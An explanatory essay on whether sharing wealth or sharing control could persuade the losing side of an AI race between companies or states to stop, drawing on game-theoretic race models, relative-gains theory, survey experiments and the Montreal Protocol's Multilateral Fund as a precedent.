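# Sharing wealth versus sharing control as compensation for losing an AI race

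## What the loser of an AI race fears and what it can be offered

An AI race is a contest between companies or states to be the first to build a much more capable artificial intelligence. The goal is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at nearly all cognitive work, or superintelligence, which would far exceed them. Several researchers, and the head of at least one AI company, have proposed calming such a race by promising the losers part of what the winner gains. Some proposals offer money and others offer a say in how the winner builds and uses the technology, but it is not obvious that one can replace the other.

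The leader, meaning the laboratory or state that is ahead, could offer its closest rival a tenth of its profits from advanced AI every year, permanently, if the rival shuts down its own programme. Even if the leader pays on time and the rival becomes rich, the rival has no advanced model, no team with recent practice in building one, and no vote on what the leader does next. It must buy its AI from the leader or go without. If the payments stop, it can do little in response.

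Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has described a similar offer, in which a coalition of democracies would use AI to gain military superiority while sharing the benefits with countries that support it. In a passage quoted in *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China*, he hopes that even the coalition's worst adversaries would eventually find it better to "give up competing with democracies in order to receive all the benefits".

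In late 2026, three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have the strongest publicly available models. Chinese developers are some months behind, and nearly everyone else trails both countries. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) identified the United States and China as the two main centers of frontier development, with companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates trying to reach the frontier.

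A lead of this kind depends largely on compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI models) and on model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough compute can run the model without anyone's permission.

### Four fears that a payment leaves in place

The loser's first fear is for its physical security. A state that has stopped its own programme faces a rival whose AI may design better weapons, break into networks and plan campaigns. In the extreme case, the rival gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all others. Amodei's bargain openly relies on this fear. He calls the shared benefits the carrot and the coalition's military superiority the stick. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, described the weaker side's position in *Davos 2026* (Carney, 2026), though he was discussing great powers in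 general and not AI. He said that countries tend to accommodate the strong in the hope that this will keep them safe, and that it will not.

Sovereignty here means that no outsider can switch off or take over the systems a country runs on. On 26 November 2026 the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, told an AI conference in Moscow that Russia must not end up in a position where someone abroad can press a button and everything stops working. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Путин* (2026), he was thinking of foreign partners who had left, leaving Russian enterprises in difficulty. He thought it no less dangerous that outsiders might covertly use the software for their own ends.

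In the same speech, Putin also argued that a model trained on foreign values quietly suggests those values to millions of people and shapes how they think. He asked scientific and cultural institutions to digitise more material so that developers could train Russian models on Russian values. A share of the profits from a foreign model would not address this fear and might worsen it, because the receiving state would earn more the more its own citizens used the model.

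Independent decision-making is broader than sovereignty. A country can keep all its systems running and still have no say in what the next generation of AI will be like, or whether anyone should build it. Putin expressed a version of this worry when he said that Russia must set its own standards of safety, quality and behaviour for its foundation models, the large general models on which others build (Telyashev, 2026, *Путин предупредил об угрозе навязывания чужих ценностей через нейросети*). Dennis and colleagues describe the same worry for poorer countries, most of which may come to rely on foreign AI while having little influence over its development.

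Exposure to risk may also entitle the loser to compensation. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, imagine a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but shares the danger that superintelligence destroys humanity. They conclude that fairness entitles her to a share of the benefits if things go well. A rival government could accept this argument and still object that compensation for a risk does not replace consent to it.

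These statements are limited evidence. Many come from one politician, speaking at an event organised by Sber, a state-owned bank with AI ambitions of its own, and in the same speech he called for faster building of data centres. Talk of foreign values is useful to anyone who wants a subsidised domestic industry. Russia is also not the rival that an American leader would most need to win over. Putin also retreated from his claim of about ten years earlier that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Anadolu's *Putin, yabancı yapay zeka teknolojilerine bağımlılık konusunda uyardı* reports him saying that the most advanced AI no longer guarantees technological superiority.

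Still, the worry about dependence was not new. A year earlier, at the same annual conference, Putin had called home-grown generative AI a matter of national sovereignty (TASS, *Russia cannot allow critical dependence on foreign AI technologies — Putin*). Countries with quite different politics say similar things. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) reports that developing countries stress control over AI and sovereignty as AI economies, and warns that "sharing" can itself reproduce dependency.

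Money still matters. Dennis and colleagues list economic growth first among three motives for sharing AI's benefits, before technological self-determination and geopolitics, and note that nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty. A poor country with no AI programme to give up may mostly want a payment. A state that could plausibly win the race, or at least stay in it, is harder to compensate.

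### Why a race erodes safety, and what a payment could change

According to Bostrom and colleagues, developers in a race invest less in safety research, are less willing to accept delays while they install and test methods of controlling the AI, and have less room for control methods that use compute or reduce the system's performance. Each of these precautions takes time or reduces performance, so in a close race a developer that takes them may lose to one that does not.

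A made-up example shows how a payment might help. Two developers have an even chance of winning a prize worth 100, but the race has a 10% chance of ending in a disaster that leaves both with nothing. One developer could take a precaution that would cut the risk of disaster to 5% but lower its own chance of winning from 50% to 45%. If the loser gets nothing, this developer can expect 0.90 × 50 = 45 without the precaution and 0.95 × 45 = 42.75 with it, so it skips the precaution.

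If both developers promise in advance that the winner will give the loser 40% of the prize, racing on is still worth 45. Taking the precaution is worth 0.95 × (0.45 × 60 + 0.55 × 40) = 46.55, so the developer does better by being careful.

The result depends on how much of the prize the winner can share. Suppose wealth makes up only 40 of the 100 points, and the other 60 represent control over the technology, which the winner keeps entirely. Even an equal split of the wealth then gives the careful developer only 44.65 points, and it goes back to cutting corners. This example doesn't prove anything about real laboratories, but it shows why a generous payment can fail when control makes up most of what is at stake.

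One argument for making such promises early is that they act as insurance. Bostrom and colleagues reason that while nobody knows who will win, most parties should favour redistributing some of the gains, because an extra unit of wealth matters less to the rich than to the poor. They apply similar reasoning to power, since most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten lives. The argument weakens once a clear leader emerges, because a party that expects to win has less reason to insure itself against losing.

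A leader may also pay its rivals to stop so that it can slow down and spend the time on safety. Michel Justen (2024), in *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on what the American government might offer other states, treats this as one of two main uses of sharing, along with drawing states into a coalition that accepts common safety rules. He adds that paying rivals could backfire. States that expect a reward for slowing down might speed up first to gain bargaining power, and a leader with a secure lead might still rush ahead faster than its safety work can keep up.

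### Benefit-sharing and power-sharing

The distinction between benefit-sharing and power-sharing also comes from Justen's essay. Benefit-sharing passes on gains from AI without much changing the balance of power between giver and receiver, while power-sharing transfers things that do change it. His examples of power-sharing are transferring model weights or offensive military technology, and granting a veto over key decisions about developing and deploying the most advanced AI.

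He sorts what a leading state could offer into four groups, and admits that they overlap:

- Financial and resource-based benefits include aid, energy, infrastructure, or a percentage of the profits of some AI-driven index.
- Frontier AI benefits are mainly monitored access to advanced models, perhaps models one to three generations behind the best.
- National security benefits run from defences against biological weapons to a place under the American nuclear umbrella. They also include verifiable commitments not to build certain offensive capabilities.
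- "Seats at the table" start with regular briefings and places in working groups. They can go as far as control rights, which are recognised powers to decide, block or stop something.

Justen counts a seat with real decision-making power as power-sharing and a seat without it as a benefit. The security group is similarly split, since an American guarantee may reassure a country that fears its neighbours but gives little comfort to one that mainly fears the United States.

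In Justen's central example, Washington thinks it imperative that China stop developing extremely advanced AI. China might worry that the United States would later break the agreement, keep full control of the technology and leave China with little in return for its restraint. This is the commitment problem: nobody believes a promise that its maker will later be able to break with few consequences. Justen suggests that if tensions were high enough, China might even attack American data centres to prevent a decisive advantage. He concludes that ordinary benefits might not be enough and that power-sharing should be considered. He argues from incentives and offers no evidence about what Chinese officials would accept, but it is hard to see why a government with that worry would settle for cash.

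Justen concedes that the line between the two kinds of sharing is blurry. He treats investment as a typical benefit, but says that a very lucrative payment the giver cannot take back starts to look like a transfer of power. Money buys chips, engineers and weapons. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) observes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that a large enough gap in economic development between two countries would probably also open a gap in military strength. A payment big enough to narrow the economic gap should therefore narrow the military one too. So the terms of a payout matter as much as its size. A yearly sum that the leader can stop keeps the receiver dependent, while the same total paid at the start could finance a new AI programme.

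Dennis and colleagues use "benefit sharing" more loosely than Justen, to cover any effort to widen international access to AI's benefits. This includes transfers of compute, data and technical talent, some of which Justen would probably call power-sharing. They also warn that a powerful state can use what it shares to pressure weaker ones into policies against their interests, which is a risk under either definition.

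### Wants that money can satisfy and wants that depend on rank

Whether a payout can be enough also depends on what the trailing party wants. Some wants are resource-satiable, meaning that enough resources would satisfy them completely. Food, housing and medical care are plausible examples. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its size when they wrote, 5% of it would give every person alive $40,000 a year. At that level of wealth, even a small share would buy a great deal, and whether the winner gives anything matters much more than whether it gives 1% or 10%.

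Positional wants depend on rank. A state that wants the strongest army in its region does not get it by becoming ten times richer while its neighbour becomes a hundred times richer. Political scientists call what one side gains compared with its rival "relative gains". Bostrom accepts in his 2025 paper that many actors have positional preferences that no quantity of resources would satisfy. He adds that even actors who would be satisfied with a share of an astronomical fortune may not find the prospect realistic enough to keep them from desperate moves in the last stage of a race. He thinks a visible shareholding would reassure them more than a vague expectation of charity.

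Bostrom favours selling shares in AGI companies to investors all over the world, including rivals. But he grants that a state such as China may keep its own programme even if it has invested heavily in American AI companies and trusts the United States to respect its property. The American government could still restrict the sale of advanced AI on security grounds, and dividends would not replace the technology China could not buy. He thinks shares might make rivals race somewhat less hard, and might be enough to dissuade them from racing if it became overwhelmingly clear that racing carried an extreme risk of catastrophe.

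Not all of the four fears fit neatly into these two kinds of want. Physical security is largely positional, since it depends on how strong the other side is. But a state may also want to keep its hospitals running without a foreign company's permission. Money cannot satisfy this wish while the permission is still necessary, but both sides can have what they want at once because neither has to outrank the other. The wish is to escape what philosophers call domination, which means being subject to another's power to interfere at will, whether or not the other uses that power. This is fairly good news for a negotiator, because although two states cannot both be the strongest, each could hold a veto over the other's most dangerous projects.

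### A ladder of offers

One can arrange the possible offers roughly by how much control each hands to the trailing party.

| Offer | What the trailing party receives | What it may still lack | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | Money, or a promised part of future profits | Any capability and any say | The Montreal Protocol's fund; the Windfall Clause |
| Company shares | A claim on profits, sometimes with votes | Protection if the host state steps in | Open Global Investment; Anthropic's flotation |
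| Revocable access | Use of the leader's models | A way to keep them if the leader withdraws them | Access to AI through its owner's servers |
| Veto | The power to block certain actions | The means to act on its own | Britain and the atomic bomb |
| Weighted votes | A part in decisions, usually in proportion to investment or use | A sure way to stop the largest members | Intelsat, the satellite organisation |
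| Joint development | A role in building the technology, with the knowledge that brings | Sole control | A proposed American and Chinese laboratory |

The order is only approximate. In Bostrom's scheme, one class of share might carry a single vote and another a thousand, so a shareholder could have more influence than a member with a small weighted vote. Access to a powerful model gives a country no right to decide anything, and it ranks above shares here only because using the model can make the country stronger. A veto may be worth less than money already received if the leader can ignore the veto in an emergency.

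Options lower in the table tend to be worse for safety, though the pattern is uneven. Cash reveals no technical secrets, but the recipient may spend it on a new programme. Access and joint development risk proliferation, the spread of a dangerous capability to more holders. Justen warns that sharing some of the technology would also give thieves more places to steal model weights from. A veto doesn't have to involve any technology, but its holder must know enough about the leader's plans to judge when to use it.

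## How large a payout must be when states compare gains

A trailing party will stop racing only if it prefers the deal to continuing. The payout it needs depends on how bad it expects losing to be and on what it might still gain by racing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) represents how bad losing is with a number, e, called enmity.

In the model, a team that builds a safe AI first receives 1, and a disaster is worth 0. A team that sees a rival build a safe AI first receives 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity toward its rivals. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it finds a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster. The model excludes enmities above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

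### Enmity and safety in a race

Armstrong and colleagues model each team's capability at building AI as a random number between 0 and a maximum called μ. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's s is the probability that its AI works without a disaster. When μ is large, capability mostly decides the race, and a team gains little by choosing less safety. The researchers then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team could do better by changing only its own.

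Suppose no team knows its own capability or any other team's. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Each team's AI is safe with probability s, and e is the difference in value a team sees between its own safe AI and a rival's, so winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also makes a disaster more likely, but only if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n when there are n teams. The gain from the cut equals the expected loss when s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is more than 1, every team chooses full safety.

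With two teams and μ = 0.5, an enmity of 1 leads to a safety level of 0.25, which means a 75% chance of disaster. The chance of disaster falls to 50% at an enmity of 0.5 and to zero at 0.25. Adding teams raises the risk, and five teams with an enmity of 0.5 face an 80% chance of disaster.

Lowering enmity makes the race safer, even if everyone keeps racing. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technologies or discoveries, merging into joint projects and agreeing on common aims. They don't mention paying the loser, but a payout would also lower enmity, since it makes losing less bad.

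The result is more striking when every team knows every other team's capability. The most capable team then always wins, but its lead over the runner-up, Δ, limits how safe it can be without being overtaken. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up must drop its own safety to just under s − Δ, which is then its expected payoff from winning. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is s(1 − e), where e is its enmity toward the leader. It therefore stays behind as long as the leader keeps s at or below Δ/e. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.25. If a payout halved the enmity, the leader could raise its safety to 0.5. Because the limit depends on the runner-up's enmity, a leader can do more safety work itself if paying its rival reduces that enmity.

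Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing more about capabilities usually makes the race more dangerous, and that the race is always safest when no team knows anything about them. This makes a payout harder to negotiate, because the leader needs to know how close its rival is before it can decide how much to offer. The researchers add that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

### The smallest payout that stops a rival

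Every team in this model keeps racing, so pricing a deal in which one team stops takes a further step. The following example illustrates that step with invented numbers.

A trailing state has an enmity of 0.8 towards the leader, so losing is worth 0.2 to it before any deal. Racing carries a 30% risk of disaster, and the state has a 40% chance of winning if there is no disaster. Racing is then worth 0.7 × (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.364.

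If the state accepts defeat, the leader can slow down, and the risk of disaster falls to 10%. Without a payout, accepting defeat is worth 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, so the state races. It will stop only if losing is worth at least 0.364 / 0.9, or about 0.404. The deal must therefore cut e from 0.8 to about 0.596, a reduction of about 0.204.

Whether money can do this depends on how much of the 0.8 loss is material. Suppose 0.3 is material loss, such as missed profits and slower growth, and 0.5 is loss of security, sovereignty and influence. A payout that covers 68% of the material loss is then enough, even though it does not reduce the other 0.5.

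Now suppose that only 0.15 of the loss is material. Paying all of it lowers e to 0.65, and accepting defeat is then worth 0.9 × 0.35 = 0.315, which is still less than 0.364. The leader must lower e by another 0.054, about 8% of what remains, and can do so only by sharing some control. The concession might be modest, perhaps a veto over one kind of weapon, but in this example no amount of money can replace it.

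The threshold varies considerably with the state's prospects. Throughout the table below, enmity before the deal is 0.8, of which 0.3 is material, and accepting defeat carries a 10% risk of disaster.

| Chance of winning if there is no disaster | Risk of disaster in a race | Value of racing on | Highest enmity at which the state stops | Share of the material loss that a payout must cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
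| 20% | 30% | 0.252 | 0.720 | 27% |
| 40% | 30% | 0.364 | 0.596 | 68% |
| 50% | 30% | 0.420 | 0.533 | 89% |
| 40% | 20% | 0.416 | 0.538 | 87% |
| 40% | 10% | 0.468 | 0.480 | More than all of it |

A state that is far behind will accept a small payout, while an equal rival wants compensation for nearly all the loss that money can make good. In the last row, where the state thinks racing is no more dangerous than stopping, full payment fails even when 0.3 of the loss is material. Evidence of danger lowers the required payout, which fits Bostrom's guess that shares might dissuade rivals once the danger became overwhelmingly clear.

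The leader would probably gain from the deal. If it also has an enmity of 0.8, racing is worth 0.7 × (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.476 to it. Under the deal it wins for certain, with a 90% chance of avoiding disaster, so it could give up as much as 0.47 of the value of its win and be no worse off than if it raced. Its rival needs only 0.204. There is room for a bargain because the deal makes the race safer and the leader certain to win.

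The payout must go to the trailing state only if it stops. If the leader promised to pay the loser however it had behaved, racing would become more attractive as well, and the deal would have to cut e by 0.383, to about 0.417. That cut is larger than the whole material loss of 0.3, so such a promise would not end the race, though it might make it gentler.

The state must also believe that it will be paid. If it puts the chance of payment below 68%, even a promise to cover its entire material loss is not enough. This is a commitment problem, and 68% may be a lot of trust to ask for in a race for a decisive strategic advantage.

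### Grieco's formula for comparing gains

The enmity model has a parameter for how much a team minds losing, but no separate one for the size of the winner's prize. In the 1980s and 1990s, political scientists debated whether states compare their own gains with those of other states, and whether this stops them from cooperating. Realists, who see international politics as a struggle among states with no higher authority to protect them, mostly thought it does.

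*Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (Grieco, 1988) draws on the realist Kenneth Waltz, who held that insecure states must ask "Who will gain more?" rather than whether both will gain. Waltz reasoned that if one state gets twice as much as the other, it may use the difference to damage or destroy its partner. Grieco calls states "defensive positionalists", meaning that they don't necessarily want to outrank every other state, but they all fear that another will pull ahead.

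He also proposed a formula, which Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, reproduces and criticises. In simpler notation it is

U = V − k(W − V)

where V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k measures how sensitive the state is to the gap. Grieco thought that k is always above zero, even between allies. He compared it to a number in Lewis Richardson's model of arms races that measures how strongly a state feels it must match another's weapons.

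Suppose a deal would give the trailing party 20 and the leader 100, and the trailing party's k is 0.5. Then U = 20 − 0.5 × 80 = −20, so the trailing party refuses the deal even though it would be richer. If the leader transfers 10, the trailing party has 30, the leader has 90, and U = 30 − 0.5 × 60 = 0. The trailing party is then indifferent, and would accept the deal if the transfer were any larger.

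Each unit transferred raises the receiver's V by one and narrows the gap between the two sides by two, so it is worth 1 + 2k to the receiver. With k = 0.5, each unit is worth 2, and a transfer of 10 makes up for a shortfall of 20. A more envious state needs a larger transfer, 20 when k = 1 and 28 when k = 2. However large k becomes, the transfer never has to exceed 40, because at that point both sides have 60 and there is no gap.

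Contrary to a common assumption, Grieco's formula implies that money can always satisfy states that care about relative gains, provided the leader can transfer enough of what it has won. But if the trailing party has a k of 2 and only 25 of the leader's 100 is money, the leader can hand over all of it and still fall short of the required 28.

For a leader with the same k, each unit transferred lowers the value of the deal by two. The deal is worth 100 + 0.5 × 80 = 140 to the leader before any transfer, and 120 after a transfer of 10. The leader would still accept 120 if its only alternative were no gain. But if it thought that racing on was worth 130, it would transfer no more than 5, and no transfer would suit both sides.

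Governments have made payments of this kind. Grieco's examples include special subsidies that drew Italy and Ireland into the European Monetary System, which linked members' exchange rates. Norway became interested in Nordek, a proposed Nordic economic arrangement, partly because Sweden offered most of the money for a development bank that would largely support Norwegian industry. West Germany ran "offset" programmes to ease American complaints about how NATO's burden was shared. These cases are encouraging, but the parties were all friendly states, and none feared that its partner would use the arrangement to overpower it.

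### When a gap in gains becomes a threat

Lieshout objected that Grieco had ignored the status quo. A state should compare a deal with what will happen if it refuses, not with zero. He wrote that a state may loathe an ally's far larger gains from an alliance but will join if the alliance saves it from destruction. In the example above, a trailing party that expects to end up at −30 if it keeps racing should accept the original offer of −20 without any payout. He also argued that differences in capability make states less sensitive to gaps in gains, which would make a party that is far behind easier to satisfy than a close rival.

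The formula can also lead to results that Grieco didn't intend. Lieshout gives the example of a deal that gives one state 25 and its partner 60. A state that refused any deal in which its partner gained more would reject this one. But with k = 0.7, the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, so the state accepts.

*Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell, 1991) traces k to the constraints that states face, whereas earlier work had mostly assumed that states either care about relative gains or don't. In Powell's model, states want wealth for its own sake, but a gap in wealth becomes dangerous when the richer side can turn it into force and use that force at an acceptable cost. When war is too costly, the same states can cooperate despite unequal gains.

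Patterns of trade offer some support for this. *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War* (Yeung and Quek, 2022) cites Gowa and Mansfield's finding that free trade was more common within military alliances than across them. A state has less reason to worry about a trading partner's gain when that partner is an ally.

Powell's argument matters a great deal for AI, because the winner of a race may be able to turn its gains into military strength very quickly. It also suggests that a leader could make a deal acceptable by lowering k. With gains of 20 and 100, the trailing party will accept without any payout if its k is below 0.25. If k is 0.5, the leader could either pay 10 or give its rival an assurance that lowers k to 0.2, such as a veto over using AI in offensive weapons. Where states compare gains mainly because they fear attack, such a control right reduces the fear itself rather than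 just compensating for it with money.

The essay *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) goes further and argues that contrasting absolute with relative gains hides more than it explains. When two states divide something they both want, one can have more only if the other has less, and any later benefits are additional. Its example is the 1993 agreement between China and India, which confirmed a border that China had largely imposed after the war of 1962. India may have benefited from the goodwill that followed, but it still got less of the territory than it wanted. A payout after an AI race would likewise be an additional benefit, and the parties would still have to settle who controls the technology.

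### Two rivals or many

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that concern about relative gains impedes cooperation between two states, but argued that the problem shrinks as the number of states grows. A state that gains less than its partner may still gain more than the states outside the deal.

An adapted version of Grieco's formula shows this. Suppose the trailing party compares its gain with the average gain of five other states, including the leader. The leader gains 100 and the other four gain nothing, so the average is 20, the same as the trailing party's own gain. With no gap, a deal that was worth −20 to the trailing party is now worth 20, even without a payout.

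This description is reasonable for a country such as France or Canada, which competes with many others of similar rank. It is less suitable for China, because China is the other main centre of frontier development and so has the strongest reason to compare itself with the United States alone.

A researcher whose project is listed in CORDIS, the European Union's database of funded research, claimed to have shown in a master's dissertation that Snidal's result fails for public goods when many states are involved and care about both kinds of gain. Public goods are benefits that reach everyone, whether or not they contributed. The evidence is thin, but the exception would matter here because a lower risk of an AI disaster is a public good, and states outside the deal would share in it without giving anything up.

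### Survey experiments on relative gains

Nobody has measured k for a government deciding whether to stop an AI programme. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on how Americans judge trade deals. These bear more on the leader's side of the bargain than on the loser's, because an American government that wanted to pay a rival would have to persuade its own voters.

Mutz and Kim (2017), in *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences*, surveyed a nationally representative sample in October 2013 and questioned 2,350 of the same people again in December. Each respondent read about a trade policy under which the United States gained jobs and its partner lost them, the partner gained jobs and the United States lost them, or both gained. If Americans cared about relative gains, those who read that only their own country gained should have supported the policy more than those who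 read that both did. Average support on a four-point scale was 2.78 when only the United States gained and 2.74 when both countries did, a difference well within the range of chance.

However, the average combined groups with opposite preferences. People who scored high on social dominance orientation, a preference for hierarchy over equality between groups, liked the policy better when the partner country lost. So did the half of the sample who already believed that trade helps one country at the other's expense. People who scored low on social dominance orientation preferred the deal in which both countries gained.

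Mutz and Kim illustrate the extreme case with an eastern European folk tale. God offers a peasant called Vladimir any wish, but will give his neighbour twice what Vladimir asks for. Vladimir asks God to take out one of his eyes. In Grieco's terms, Vladimir's k must be above 1, because otherwise seeing his neighbour lose two eyes would not make up for losing one himself.

Americans also weigh their own side's losses very heavily. When the policy cost one American job and created 1,000 jobs abroad, only 22% supported it.

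Yeung and Quek thought Mutz and Kim's comparison mixed two motives. Some respondents might welcome an advantage over the partner country while others disliked harming it, and the effects could cancel out. In August 2018, during the trade war between the United States and China, they surveyed 1,733 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Some read that removing import limits would benefit both countries, and half of this group also read that the partner's citizens would gain significantly more than Americans.

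When the partner was China, this extra information lowered average support from 4.40 to 3.69 on a scale from 0 to 6. When the partner was an unnamed country, average support fell by only 0.29, which could be chance. So people compare gains, and more so with a rival, as Powell's argument would predict. Even so, average support for the deal in which China gained more stayed above the scale's midpoint of 3.

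Other respondents read about new import limits that would help Americans and hurt the partner. Yeung and Quek told half of them that the partner would lose more than Americans gained. This lowered support by 0.57 when the partner was China and by 0.80 when it was the unnamed country, although someone who cared only about relative position should have liked the limits better. Respondents' concern for the people who would be hurt outweighed their wish to get ahead.

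The two studies suggest that the public could support a deal in which both sides gain, even when people compare who gains more, at least in trade. They are weaker evidence about AI, because officials may be more competitive than the public, import limits don't threaten anyone's survival, and neither study asked people whether they would pay a rival directly. Yeung and Quek also describe an earlier experiment by Herrmann, Tetlock and Diascro, in which Americans supported trade restrictions most strongly when their country lost ground to a partner that was both wealthy and an enemy. That situation is the closest to how an American voter would see paying China to stop.

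### What the calculations leave out

Adding money and control into a single figure for enmity treats them as interchangeable at a fixed rate, so in the example a state could trade away all its sovereignty for enough cash. A real government may have some minimum of control that it won't sell at any price. The whole answer also depends on the split between material and other losses, which is a guess.

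Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that their model is much simplified. Every team has the same enmity and settles immediately on its final level of safety. The authors suggest that others could add uncertain information, unequal enmities and a race that unfolds over time. The model also leaves out bargaining, so it can't show who would gain more from a deal. Separate models cover a leader passing technology to a laggard and companies pledging part of their profits in advance.

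The calculations above leave out what the receiver does with the money. In Grieco's formula, a transfer of 10 only narrows the gap, but by Powell's reasoning, the leader should worry about any payout its rival could turn into military force.

The most serious omission may be timing. The calculations treat the deal as a single exchange, but a leader would probably pay over many years, out of profits it doesn't yet have. A leader that paid everything at the start would have nothing left to withhold if its rival secretly restarted its AI programme.

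## The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund: a payment that secured cooperation

Governments have dealt with this timing problem at least once. Since 1991, under the Montreal Protocol, a treaty agreed in 1987, rich countries have paid poorer ones in instalments to give up chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which absorbs harmful ultraviolet light. The treaty's first targets were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. The money helped to bring in countries that had refused to join, which is an encouraging precedent for paying a trailing party to stop, although the recipients also got half the votes on how to spend it.

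### Why India and China refused to join

The 1987 text gave developing countries ten extra years to phase out CFCs. It also mentioned subsidies and the exchange of technical information, but many of these countries regarded this as little more than a promise, as Pfluger explains in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2010). India and China refused to sign unless industrialised countries paid all the extra costs of switching to other chemicals.

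The two countries used only a small fraction of ozone-depleting substances, but they had 35% of the world's people and fast-growing demand. Even if China, India, Indonesia and Brazil had kept to the treaty's limits, their growth during the ten-year delay could have doubled CFC production from its 1986 level. They could undo other countries' restraint by continuing to grow, as a close rival in an AI race could by continuing to develop AI.

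China mainly wanted economic growth. It had twelve CFC factories by 1989, and its refrigerator exporters wanted to keep selling to countries that had joined the treaty. India's worries were closer to those of a state that expects to lose an AI race. Its government feared becoming dependent on replacement chemicals that Indian companies could not make, and critics accused rich countries of "green imperialism", or using environmental rules for economic or political gain. Pfluger adds that even accepting foreign money was politically risky in India.

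The treaty's members rewrote the terms in London in June 1990. The United Nations Environment Programme's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) records India's representative as saying that the original text had discriminated against developing countries and that the new one met many of their concerns. She and her Chinese counterpart promised to recommend the new text to their governments. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

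The London meeting created a Multilateral Fund of $160 million for three years, which could grow by up to $80 million as more countries joined. Britain offered at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers of the chemicals joined. India and China could therefore see that joining would increase the fund.

The new text also linked the recipients' duties to the donors' payments, stating that developing countries' capacity to comply would depend on the money and technology they received. If a country could not comply because this help had fallen short, it could notify the treaty's secretariat, and nobody could start non-compliance proceedings against it until the members had met to discuss the problem. This eased the commitment problem on both sides. Donors could pay project by project and stop if a recipient cheated, while recipients had a recognised excuse for delay if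 the donors stopped paying.

### What the Fund pays for

The Fund covers "agreed incremental costs", which are the extra costs of giving up a chemical compared with carrying on as before. The treaty's members agree on which costs qualify.

This invented example applies the main rules. A company in a developing country makes refrigerators, using CFCs as the coolant and in the insulating foam. It asks the Fund for $2 million.

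| Item | Company's request | Amount accepted | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converting the existing production line | $900,000 | $900,000 | The switch requires it |
| Patents and new designs | $100,000 | $100,000 | The switch requires them |
| Retraining staff | $50,000 | $50,000 | The switch requires it |
| Dearer chemicals for four years | $600,000 | $150,000 | Running costs count only for a transition period, here one year |
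| A second line to raise output | $350,000 | $0 | Growth is not a cost of the switch |
| Savings from less wasteful machines | Not mentioned | −$100,000 | Savings reduce the grant |
| Total | $2,000,000 | $1,100,000 | |

Suppose also that a company in a rich country owns 15% of the factory. The Fund does not compensate such owners, so it cuts the grant by 15%, to $935,000. The factory pays for the rest of its plans itself.

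Under the scale of contributions for 1991, the United States would have provided 25% of this grant, or about $234,000. Japan would have provided about $125,000, the Soviet Union $110,000 and Britain $53,000. An agency such as the World Bank would have managed the project. Because the grant exceeds $500,000, the Fund's Executive Committee would have had to approve it first.

The Multilateral Fund compensates a country for the cost of giving up ozone-depleting chemicals, regardless of how much harm the country could do by refusing. India and China could have done damage to the ozone layer that far exceeded the cost of converting their factories, but the Fund paid them nothing extra for this. The price stayed low because the countries were negotiating over machinery and chemicals.

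The rules also discouraged companies from building factories just so the Fund would pay to convert them. In 1990, the members left it to the Executive Committee to set cut-off dates. In 1995, the committee decided not to pay for converting any capacity companies installed after 25 July of that year.

### What donors paid and what they got

Donors approved about $5.2 billion in contributions for 1991 to 2026. This total is the sum of the first $240 million and the eleven later replenishments in the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026). The panel, which advises the treaty's members, reports that the Fund has approved $4.38 billion for 10,363 projects in 144 countries, an average of about $420,000 each. Of these projects, 87% are complete.

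By November 2026, countries had phased out 99.5% of the production and use of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office. The atmosphere is recovering much more slowly because CFCs can last 40 to 150 years. American government scientists calculated in 2022 that ozone-depleting gases in the stratosphere over the middle latitudes had fallen about halfway from their peak to their 1980 level.

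Donors have mostly kept their promise, though with delays and arguments. When members met in Copenhagen in 1992, France, Britain, Italy and the Netherlands were behind on payments for 1991 and 1992 and unwilling to pledge more, according to Down To Earth's *Anxiety helps hasten ozone safety deadlines*. India Environment Portal's *Ozone protection* reports that India, the second-largest producer of CFCs, was still unhappy with its share of the money at the end of the decade.

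The latest negotiations ended in Kigali in November 2026 with $695 million for 2027 to 2029. Only $360 million of this is new money, less than in any earlier replenishment, and the rest was carried over. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported during the talks that the panel estimated the need at between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion. The Ozone Secretariat nevertheless called the package adequate.

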